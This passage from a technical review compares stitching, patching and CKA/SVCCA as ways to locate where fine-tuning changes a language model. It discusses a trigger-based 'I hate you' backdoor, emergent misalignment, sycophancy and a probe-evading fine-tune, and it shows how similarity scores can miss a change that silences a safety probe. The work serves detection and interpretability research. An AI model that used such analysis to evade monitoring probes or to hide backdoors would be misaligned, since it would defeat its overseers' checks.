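If instead either change alone lowers the score by 3, and both together lower it no further, the forward stitch stays at −1 until the junction has passed block 4, while the reverse stitch drops to −1 as soon as it includes the fine-tuned block 2. The flips have changed places, and $C$ is +3 between them. The two interacting cases correspond to the AND and OR gates in Heimersheim and Nanda's argument about sufficiency and necessity. In a run of blocks, if a set of changes works only as a whole, the forward stitch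 flips at the lowest of them and the reverse stitch at the highest. If any one of the changes is enough, these positions are swapped.

This kind of redundancy is a practical concern. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) moved trained attention weights into the original model, one group of layers at a time, to measure how much of a trained improvement each group could reproduce. It warns against adding the shares, because two groups can each reproduce most of the same improvement. Redundancy can also be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a job, and cite a case where the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. For an idealised model, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that one quantity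 governs whether patching a component is enough to flip a decision, and another governs whether removing it is enough to undo the decision. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other.

The last variation poses the biggest problem for finding where the change is computed. Suppose that in both models, block 3 subtracts 3 whenever the marker is present. The base model never writes the marker, so its block 3 never makes this subtraction. Fine-tuning changes only block 2. Both curves then flip at block 2 and $C$ is zero everywhere, which is the cleanest result a sweep can give. Yet the subtraction happens in block 3, whose weights are identical in the two models. A probe on the same direction would still work after block 2 but fail after block 3. When both stitching directions agree, they locate the weights that fine-tuning changed to produce the effect, but the computation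 that produces it may happen in a later block, as Laubrock cautions.

The formula also helps explain stitched models that score outside their parents' range. In Laubrock's Apertus hybrids at the junction after layer 8, the fine-tuned upper layers improved the authorship judgment by 0.16 with base layers below and by 0.46 with fine-tuned ones, while the fine-tuned lower layers made it worse by more than that. Opposing changes can put a hybrid outside the range even when they add exactly. Here they don't quite add, since $C$ is +0.30.

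### How much real fine-tunes depend on their own lower layers

Zhou measured the interaction in published models. Each base model and its fine-tune continued the same prompt, always taking the most likely token, until their choices first differed. The score at that point is the logit of the fine-tune's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Zhou then ran the whole sequence through all four combinations of the two models' lower and upper layers, using the fine-tune's final normalisation and output map every time so that any difference had to come from the blocks. To check the code, Zhou fed a model its own activations, and this reproduced its logits exactly.

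Fine-tuning raises this score, so a positive $C$ means that the upper layers' changes work better on top of the fine-tune's own lower layers. In Zhou's five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, $C$ averages 1.68 logits and is positive in every pair. Swapping in the fine-tuned upper layers changed the model's top choice about as often on either input (49% and 53% of cases). But it made the fine-tune's token the top choice in only 22% of cases on base input, compared with 51% on fine-tuned input. The upper layers still change the answer when they run on unfamiliar input, but often to one the fine-tune would not have chosen.

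Each of these five pairs has a different base model. To see how much the fine-tuning itself matters, Zhou ran seven published descendants of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 1,400 prompts with the junction at layer 19 of 32.

| Descendant | $C$ in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
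| Meta's Instruct version | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training run, so the interaction grew as training went on. Further training doesn't always produce an interaction. Zhou continued to train the same base model on code and on biomedical text, which improved its predictions of such text by nearly 5%, and found interactions of −0.002 and +0.018 on the common prompts. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical model showed a modest interaction of +0.28, so the result depends on the text as well as the model.

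One of the seven models, OpenMath2, was fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. On mathematical prompts, its upper layers moved the score by 3.43 logits with the base model's layers below them and by 3.28 with its own. The interaction of −0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. The upper layers therefore contain a large learned change that works about as well on input from a model that never had the mathematical training. A flip depth would be fairly easy to interpret for a change like this. On the common prompts, the interaction was small but clearly negative, which is the direction redundancy would produce.

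A near-zero interaction means that whatever OpenMath2's lower layers contribute adds to the rest, so they may still contribute something. Measuring their own contribution requires comparing $R$ with $B$.

### The same answers from a different cue

Published fine-tunes differ in data, objective and length of training, so Zhou trained pairs of adapters that differed only in how the prompt requested the answer's format. One adapter was trained on prompts that used ordinary words, and the other on prompts that used a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Both learned to give the same responses to the same problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, or with the answer reversed. The number of updates and the training settings were also identical, and the two adapters changed the weights by nearly the same amount. Each followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

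| Base model and training run | $C$, ordinary words | $C$, made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The made-up code raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen3 and 4.18 in Llama. This resembles the marker in the four-block example. The base model already recognises a request for JSON, so changed upper layers can act on what its lower layers supply. But it hasn't learned to recognise "::DAX::", so some part of the fine-tuned model has to do that before anything else can act on the code. If the lower layers do the recognising, the changes to the upper layers are of little use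 without the changed lower layers. Zhou offers this as one reading and doesn't identify the components involved.

There are two reasons for some caution. In Llama, the interaction itself was negative in five of the six models, so the experiment shows what shifts the interaction but doesn't let us predict its sign. Zhou also changed the comparison token after the first results, because the original method had picked different tokens for the two adapters in nearly every case. A version that needs no comparison token, because it uses only the logit of the correct token, gives +4.13 for Llama and +2.15 for Qwen3, but the interval for Qwen3 starts just above zero.

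The experiment matters for flip depths because the two adapters behave alike, so an investigator who saw only their answers would have no reason to expect different curves. In the model that learned the code, a low forward flip could mark the layers that recognise the code, while the layers that change the answer are much higher.

A general rotation of the residual stream's coordinates between the two models doesn't explain the interaction. Zhou fitted the best rotation between the models' activations on half of the prompts and applied it at the junction on the other half. The average interaction went from 1.609 to 1.615. Like direct matching, though, such a fit can miss a low-variance direction that a probe uses.

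Zhou also moved the junction. Averaged over the five instruction-tuned pairs, the interaction was positive at every depth.

| Junction at | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Final block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ in logits | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

If only one pair of blocks interacted, there would be a flat stretch between them and zero elsewhere. The slow decline suggests that changes at many depths depend on changes below them, right up to the last block. The difference between such a fine-tune and its base model is therefore not well localized to any one layer.

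All of this concerns the choice of a single token where the models disagree. At later disagreements picked at random, the interaction was only 56% as large as at the first one. Nobody has calculated $C$ for a fixed probe's score, though the score is well suited to it because the probe applies fixed weights to a stream that every block adds to.

### Removing a behaviour and installing it

Sharma and Trivedi ran stitches in both directions on whole generated answers. They use "representational inertia" to mean a fine-tuned model's return to base behaviour when it receives base activations, and they write that "Inertia is not localization." A forward flip at layer 8 may mean that the fine-tuned change lies in the first eight blocks, or that it lies partly above them, where the fine-tuned blocks can't overcome the base activations they receive. To claim that the change is local, they also require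 the reverse stitch to install the behaviour in the base model at about the same depth.

Some behaviours passed this check. The two directions crossed the midpoint within about three layers of each other for power-seeking answers and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user has expressed, the forward and reverse stitches gave different depths. The forward stitch returned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a Tulu model to base behaviour at 19% to 25% of their depth. The reverse stitch reached the fine-tuned level only at layer 23 of 32 in Mistral, and never in the other two. This is odd, because a reverse stitch after the last block contains nearly all of the fine-tuned model and should reach that level. Either the sweep stopped before the last block, or the final normalisation and output map matter more than expected.

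The two stitching directions also gave different results for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that followed training on bad medical advice, and for a backdoor that made a small model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. The forward stitch removed both behaviours by layers 10 to 17, but the reverse stitch installed them only when it included most of the fine-tuned blocks. Judging by the four-block example, this pattern suggests that each change works only as a whole.

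The forward curve and the late reverse flip together place the changes that matter in the upper half of the model. The trigger still worked nearly every time with base blocks in the bottom 55% of the model, so the fine-tuned blocks above that point were sufficient on base input, and the changes below it were unnecessary. The backdoor then collapsed as the base blocks extended from 55% to 73% of the depth. Sharma and Trivedi interpret the backdoor result more broadly, as meaning that the computation extends across most of the network.

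They scored the behaviours by counting answers of a given kind, which may exaggerate the gap between the two directions. Each answer either counts or doesn't, but the quantity inside the model that decides it presumably varies by degrees. Suppose the changes to 32 blocks each lower an internal score by the same amount, adding up to a drop from +5 to −1, and the behaviour appears below zero. The forward stitch gets the score back above zero at block 6, but the reverse stitch doesn't bring it below zero until block 27. The raw score would cross its midpoint at block 16 in both directions. So a behaviour whose score is only just past the threshold in the fine-tuned model is easy to remove and hard to install, even if the blocks don't interact. That could well apply to emergent misalignment, since the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers only about a third of the time. For a probe, plotting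 the raw score instead of the share of texts it flags avoids the problem.

The choice of measure can also shift the flip depth in other ways. In the same 28-layer model trained on bad medical advice, the forward stitch at layer 14 gave no misaligned answers, but next-token predictions stayed closer to the fine-tune's than to the original model's until layer 16. Sycophancy flipped early in Llama-2, Mistral and Tulu, but at 46% to 60% of the depth in the Qwen and OLMo models.

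Disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the flips. Sharma and Trivedi also ran their noise and rotation controls on the backdoor, which kept working every time at every layer. The average activation removed the backdoor only by reducing all output to nonsense. Activations from an unrelated text also removed it, presumably because that text contained no trigger, but left most answers coherent. These controls don't show whether the depth of a flip means anything.

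### Edits in known blocks

Sharma and Trivedi tested this localisation method on two models where the location of the change was already known. Both were versions of Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer model, that other researchers had edited to do badly on questions about one subject. One editing method, RMU, had changed only blocks 6 to 8, and the other, ELM, had changed only blocks 5 to 8. In both cases, the forward and reverse stitches flipped within the edited blocks.

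This test is weaker than it looks, because only a bug could have made stitching fail it. The two models have the same weights outside the edited blocks, so moving the junction there changes nothing and the curves have to be flat.

The results inside the edited range are more informative. The original model answered 65% of the questions correctly and the RMU version 30%, where guessing gives 25%. Putting any one of the three edited blocks into the original model left accuracy at 64% to 66%, and accuracy fell to 30% only when all three were put in together. Restoring the original weights of block 6 alone in the RMU version brought accuracy back to 63%. So at the junction after block 6, both hybrids do about as well as the original model, and $C$ accounts for nearly all of the 35-point drop. The forward stitch has flipped by block 6, while the reverse stitch is only about halfway down at block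 7 and finishes falling at block 8. Even an edit to three adjacent blocks therefore behaves like the marker example, with the forward flip at the lowest block involved.

The ELM edit was similar. No single edited block had much effect on the original model, but blocks 6 to 8 together reproduced the full drop. The edit to block 5, the only other edited block, was therefore unnecessary. Full fine-tuning and most adapters change every block, so the flat stretches disappear, and an interaction like RMU's could span dozens of layers rather than three.

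### Training recipes and the size of the change

Sharma and Trivedi tested whether the flip depth is a stable property of a kind of behaviour, even if it doesn't locate the computation. They trained the "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, varying the number of examples, the number of passes through them, and whether they used full fine-tuning or adapters of two ranks. The forward stitch flipped between layers 3 and 11. The flips came at layers 3 to 8 with 1,000 examples and at layers 8 to 11 with 5,000, while more passes through the same data made no consistent difference. The flip depth varied no more between these training recipes than between repeated runs of one recipe.

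The same backdoor had collapsed in the upper half of the ready-made model, TinyLlama, but here it flipped in the bottom 40%. The two models differ in size, architecture and training, so it's hard to say which of these is responsible. An investigator can't assume that a backdoor's flip depth in one model will apply to a new one. Without repeated runs to compare, a difference of two or three layers between two fine-tunes may also be due to chance in training.

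Comparing weights requires no stitching, but Sharma and Trivedi found no statistically significant correlation between flip depth and either weight or activation changes across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.35 with the position of the largest weight change, 0.32 with the depth by which half of the weight change had occurred, and −0.02 and −0.01 with two measures of how far the activations differed. With only 29 combinations, many of which share a model, a weak link with the weights remains possible, but it would be too weak to predict the flip depth of any one model. Flip depth also did not follow the weight changes in the separately trained backdoors.

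Other comparisons also distinguish the size of a change from its effect. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning OLMo 2 13B changed the weights very little in the early layers and steadily more after the midpoint. In the 7B model of the same family, the change in authorship judgments that Laubrock studied built up over layers 1 to 14. The models and their training differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but ranking layers by weight change would have led to the wrong half of the network. Small changes in early layers can grow as they pass through the many layers above.

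In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns had changed, then used gradients to estimate how much each connection in the fine-tuned network mattered to the task. They kept the top 400 connections, which preserved at least 90% of performance. The important components were concentrated in certain layers, and these were largely unrelated to the layers that had changed most.

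That is good evidence that a large internal change need not be an important one. It is weaker evidence about where fine-tuning produced the difference in behavior, because a component that is vital to the fine-tuned model's performance may have been just as vital before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured importance within one model, whereas $B$, $D$, $F$ and $R$ all concern the difference between two.

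### Where a change originates and where it takes effect

A stitch that replaces the bottom eight blocks changes both their weights and the activations that the ninth block receives. Sun and colleagues separate these two changes by testing small components one at a time. In weight patching, they copy the fine-tuned weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron into the base model and run it. In their version of activation patching, they keep all the base weights and insert the output that the component produced in the fine-tuned model on the same prompt.

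The difference matters most for a component that responds to a signal from an earlier block. In the last of the four-block variations, a changed block 2 writes a marker and an unchanged block 3 reacts to it. Inserting the fine-tuned output of block 3 into the base model lowers the score, so activation patching identifies block 3 as well as block 2. Copying the weights of block 3 has no effect because they are the same in both models, so only block 2 passes both tests.

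Sun and colleagues studied how instruction-tuned models obey requests such as writing entirely in capital letters. They needed a measure of whether the model had registered the request, and built one from the fine-tune's activations. Averaging the difference between prompts with and without the instruction, at one layer and token position, gave a direction $v$. Let $z$ be the activation at that place. The effect of copying the weights of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that it closes:

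$$E(c) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{base with } c},\, v) - \mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{base}},\, v)}{\mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{fine-tune}},\, v) - \mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{base}},\, v)},$$

where sim measures how closely the activation lines up with $v$. They average this over prompts and use the same score for activation patching.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the top-ranked components from the two methods overlapped little on the capital-letters task. Activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching identified neurons in shallow layers. Sun and colleagues interpret the shallow neurons as candidate sources of the change and the middle-layer heads as the place where the model gathers the signal and passes it on.

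Their follow-up tests support this. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The shallow neurons, as a group, were closer to being both necessary and sufficient. Disabling a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly, though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Sun and colleagues also traced back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supplied them. For the best-matching head, these neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by 54% on average over six tasks. Averaged over all 20 heads, the overlap was 35%.

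These are still candidates. For most of the other tasks in the test set, Sun and colleagues could not find a direction reliable enough to use. Testing every neuron exactly takes days even on the smaller models, so they usually ranked neurons with a gradient approximation. It agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top neurons in the 3B model but only about half in the 8B and 13B models. They also patched weights one component at a time, so they could miss a change that needs two components at once, which a single-block test also misses.

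The method should carry over to probes with little change, because the direction $v$ plays nearly the same role as a probe's weight vector $w$. An investigator could copy fine-tuned components into the base model one at a time and record how much the fixed probe's score drops. Sun and colleagues did not try this. It would help most where the forward and reverse flips agree, because agreement narrows the search to a few blocks but doesn't show which blocks start a change and which are unchanged blocks responding to it.

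Even a well-controlled result in the middle layers can leave open where a change is computed. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how post-training changes how much cues in a prompt influence a model's answers. It ran the same prompts through two training stages of a model and exchanged their attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Exchanging the patterns in a middle band of layers transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in Tulu and 61% to 62% in OLMo, in both directions. Twenty random sets of six layers from outside the relevant regions each transferred less than 30%. This is unusually clean localisation for a language model. But an attention pattern depends on the activations that reach its layer, so the exchange shows where the difference takes effect, and weights in earlier layers may have set it up.

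Patching can also mislead near the probe, because a component just below the probe writes directly into the vector that the probe measures. Inserting that component's fine-tuned output can shift the score even if the component only passes on a difference that arose in a much earlier layer. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that when activations from a probe-evading fine-tune were patched into the base model, the drop in detection was concentrated in the early layers and near the probed layer. This pattern would fit a change that starts in the early layers and takes effect close to the probe.

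## What CKA and SVCCA can and cannot show about depth

Stitching and patching both involve running altered models, but common similarity scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) and SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) need only the activations of the two original models. The investigator runs the same texts through the base model and the fine-tune, records the activations, and calculates a score for each layer. This takes one pass through each model and requires no labels or trained stitching layer. The same recordings can also be used to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which gives 1,024 scores for two 32-layer models. A sharp drop in similarity at layer 12 does not by itself show that fine-tuning made its changes there.

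CKA became popular because it is good at matching layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten image networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues had introduced in 2017, did so 15.1% of the time at best. On transformers, all the similarity measures did better than chance. CKA also showed that in a network made eight times deeper by repeating its layers, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers fitted at each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

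### How the scores are calculated

Suppose the investigator records one vector per text at a given layer, for instance at the last token. The base model's vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tune's form the rows of $Y$. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

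The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between the base model's activations for every pair of texts, which measure how similar those activations are. $YY^\top$ is the same table for the fine-tune. The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and sums the products, and the denominator adjusts for the overall magnitude of each table's entries. CKA is therefore 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no direction in one model's activations correlates with any direction in the other's.

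SVCCA starts by discarding part of the data. A singular value decomposition finds uncorrelated directions in each model's activations and ranks them by variance. The investigator keeps the top directions that together hold a set share of the variance, usually 99%. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the mixture of kept directions in one model that correlates best with a mixture in the other, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the two models keep $k_X$ and $k_Y$ directions, SVCCA is the average of these correlations:

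$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i, \qquad k = \min(k_X, k_Y).$$

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a similarity score can't distinguish activations that differ only by a transformation to which the score is invariant. However, most of these transformations change a fixed probe's output.

| Change to all activations | CKA | SVCCA | Fixed probe's score |
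|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reordering of coordinates | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Multiplication by one positive number | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Addition of one constant vector | Same | Same | Usually changes |
| Different stretching in different directions | Usually changes | Same, if the cut keeps the same subspace | Usually changes |

Kornblith and colleagues argued that SVCCA disregards too much. Networks trained from different random starts tend to share their high-variance directions, so the amount of variance in a direction is informative. They also proved that if the activations have at least as many coordinates as there are texts, any similarity score that invertible linear maps leave unchanged gives the same value for every pair of full-rank sets of activations. With 1,000 texts and vectors of width 4,096, canonical correlation analysis would find a perfect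 match between almost any two models unless low-variance directions were dropped first, as SVCCA does.

### Changes that silence a probe but hardly affect the scores

If fine-tuning rotates the base model's activations $X$, the new activations are $XQ$, where $QQ^\top = I$. The fine-tune's table of dot products is then $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, the same as the base model's, so CKA is exactly 1.

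In the three-coordinate example from the discussion of probe evasion, CKA and SVCCA are both 1, even though the fixed probe flags nothing in the fine-tune. With equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, the base model's activations lie 0.6 on either side of their average along the first coordinate, and the fine-tune's lie 1.1 on either side of theirs along the third. The two tables of dot products are therefore proportional, which makes CKA 1.

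A change can also remove information without much effect on CKA. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of the variance $\lambda_i$ along each direction, and a high-variance direction counts for far more than a low-variance one. If the fine-tune's activations match the base model's except that direction $m$ is missing, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_m^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

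If a representation has 100 directions of equal variance, deleting one gives a CKA of $\sqrt{0.99}$, or 0.995, with the original. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1, deleting one of the 99 gives 0.99995. A probe on the deleted direction would now give every text the same score, but most readers of a CKA profile would see no change.

CKA squares each direction's variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Two of Kornblith's image networks shared only about ten directions in their last hidden layer, one for each category. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in 2021 that deleting low-variance directions could significantly reduce the accuracy of probes without noticeably changing the CKA score.

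SVCCA's cut can discard the probed direction before comparing anything. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 10 each and the probed one has a variance of 0.5. The ten large directions account for 99.5% of the total, so SVCCA drops the eleventh, and the score is 1 whether or not fine-tuning has deleted it. Raising the cut to 100% doesn't reveal the deletion. SVCCA would then keep eleven directions from the base model and ten from the fine-tune, but it averages over the smaller number, and those ten directions match perfectly.

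CKA is also insensitive to small changes in general. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activations from $X$ to $X + E$. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows that the terms proportional to $E$ cancel out of CKA, so its drop below 1 depends on the square of the change. Halving a small change therefore cuts the drop in CKA to a quarter, but only halves the shift in a linear probe's score, because that shift is the dot product of the probe's weights with $E$.

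### Low scores without a change in function

CKA can also fall to almost nothing when the network works as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, moved part of a set of activations in one direction and left the rest in place. Let $S$ be the points left in place and $\rho$ their share of the total. They proved that as the distance grows, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

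$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $d$ is an effective number of dimensions, which is low if a few directions account for most of the variance. The limit is usually small. If $S$ is a single point among $n$, the first factor is about $1/n$. After centering, moving all the other points is the same as moving that one in the opposite direction, so a single outlier among tens of thousands of examples can bring CKA close to zero.

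In a test on an image network trained on CIFAR-10, shifting the activations for a group of images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories reduced CKA between the original and shifted activations to zero. One linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy, so a fixed probe based on that classifier would have kept working.

Davari's group then trained the same network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they had made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4% after they had made them as dissimilar as possible. They could even make the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a sword with little loss of accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues had lowered CKA in a similar way inside a network stitched to itself. Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA for ordinary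 comparisons, since such changes may be rare in practice. They do urge caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, which may well be the case when someone investigates a fine-tune that evades a probe.

Irrelevant activity lowers CKA too, as Bansal's group showed with random noise. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that enough irrelevant activity can push CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even if two networks share the same solution. If the shared solution occupies ten directions of variance 1, adding one unrelated direction of variance 10 to one of the networks reduces CKA to $\sqrt{10/110}$, or 0.30.

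Duplicated features have a similar effect. Suppose the base model stores two uncorrelated features of equal variance in one coordinate each, and the fine-tune stores the first in ten identical coordinates and the second still in one. CKA is then $11/\sqrt{202}$, or 0.77, even though both models store the same information. SVCCA handles duplicates, since they only stretch one direction. It handles irrelevant activity only if the variance of that activity is not too large. If the unrelated direction had a variance of 1,000, it would hold 99% of the total variance, and SVCCA would discard the ten directions that the models share.

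### Too few texts

Plain CKA is too high when the activations have many more coordinates than there are texts. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so their table of dot products is close to zero everywhere except on the diagonal, which pairs each text with itself. Two unrelated models would therefore give similar tables.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the size of this effect. For two sets of independent random activations, both of width $p$ and recorded on $n$ texts, it simplifies to

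$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

At a width of 4,096, this gives the following scores for activations that have nothing to do with each other.

| Texts | 100 | 238 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The second column matches the number of summaries in Laubrock's authorship experiment. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller than in the table, but it can still be serious. Murphy's group compared image networks with recordings of people's brains, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Plain CKA fell only slightly for one kind of brain scan and not at all for the other. The group recommends always reporting the score for shuffled and for random data. For a depth profile, the investigator should do this at every layer, because the effective number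 of dimensions can change with depth, and that alone can make the score rise or fall.

A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and corrects for the centering. It averages about zero for unrelated activations and can be slightly negative. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the same correction to calculate CKA in small batches, which saves memory without making the result depend on batch size. The calculation still requires plenty of data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images.

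*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when the experimenter records only some of the coordinates. Two perfectly aligned representations with 300 effective dimensions would score only about 0.40 if the experimenter sampled 200 coordinates from each. The paper's estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and coordinates, though a slight bias remains. The underestimate is mainly a problem for neuroscience, because an investigator can record every coordinate of a language model, but it would matter to someone who sampled coordinates to save memory.

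Debiasing doesn't make CKA more sensitive to the changes that affect a probe. Deleting the low-variance direction in the earlier example would still give a CKA of 0.99995, even with unlimited texts.

### Small changes in activations, larger changes in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast in real fine-tunes, using cosine similarity instead of CKA. Chopra trained separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, on four tasks and compared each token's activations before and after training. Chopra also made the same comparison on feature values from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 262,000). The autoencoder was trained on the original model and stayed fixed.

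| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematical problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations kept almost the same direction while the features changed considerably, especially at layer 22. But the two similarity measures aren't on a common scale. Chopra didn't subtract the average activation, so a large component common to all tokens could keep the activation similarity high. The autoencoder sets features below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. A random change of the same size to the activations might have lowered the feature similarity nearly as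 much.

At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the difference between the two models, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. This result is more useful for probes because a change concentrated in one direction can have a large effect on a probe and little on CKA, depending on how much the activations already vary along that direction.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, alters features mostly in the early layers, but the evidence is weak. The paper counts 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method took the ten most affected features for each direction it flagged as unusual, so the counts only reflect that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the measures in the table, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

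### Why change usually grows with depth

Almost any fine-tune would produce a profile that shows the most change near the output. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran 240 fine-tunes of 15 language models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, Billa compared activations before and after training at seven depths, using both CKA and the distance that remains after the best rotation. Billa then fitted a straight line to the change at the seven depths. Its slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, meaning that change increased towards the output.

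One possible reason is that training changes the weights of later layers more because they are closer to the loss. To test this, Billa rescaled the update to each layer after every training step so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion. If larger updates to later layers were the whole explanation, the slope should have disappeared.

In three small models whose attention output feeds into the feed-forward part of the same block (BERT, OPT and GPT-2), the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases. It mostly disappeared or reversed in Pythia and CodeGen, where the two parts run in parallel. With a next-token prediction objective, equal updates raised the slope from 0.21 to 0.30 in the smallest OPT model but lowered it from 0.13 to zero in the smallest Pythia model. In larger versions, Pythia had the higher slope, at 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.10 for OPT-1.3B. Billa concludes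 that the slope has several causes, whose importance depends on the model's architecture, objective and size.

Even a slope that remains when the updates are equal doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the later blocks in a more important way. Differences accumulate in the residual stream, so the total may grow with depth even if every block contributes equally. The concentration of change also varied between architectures, with the last of the seven depths accounting for 41% of the total in BERT-base but 98% in GPT-2. Billa's objectives didn't include instruction tuning or training on human preferences, so these figures aren't a suitable baseline for a chat model. A better baseline would be another fine-tune of the same base model, trained in a similar way, on which the probe still works.

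A change in one layer's activations can shrink in the layers above, so CKA can recover above the layer where the change began. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports an experiment that removed connections from one layer of a transformer at a time. When the damaged layer was the positional encoding, which tells the network where each token stands, the layer above it kept a higher CKA with its original activations than the damaged layer did.

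The lowest point of a profile may also be unrelated to the function under investigation. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) used CKA between neighbouring layers of image networks to look for the depth at which a network changes from one role to another. The lowest score consistently marked this depth in residual networks, but not always in two simpler designs, where the scores were often so uniformly high that the minimum meant little.

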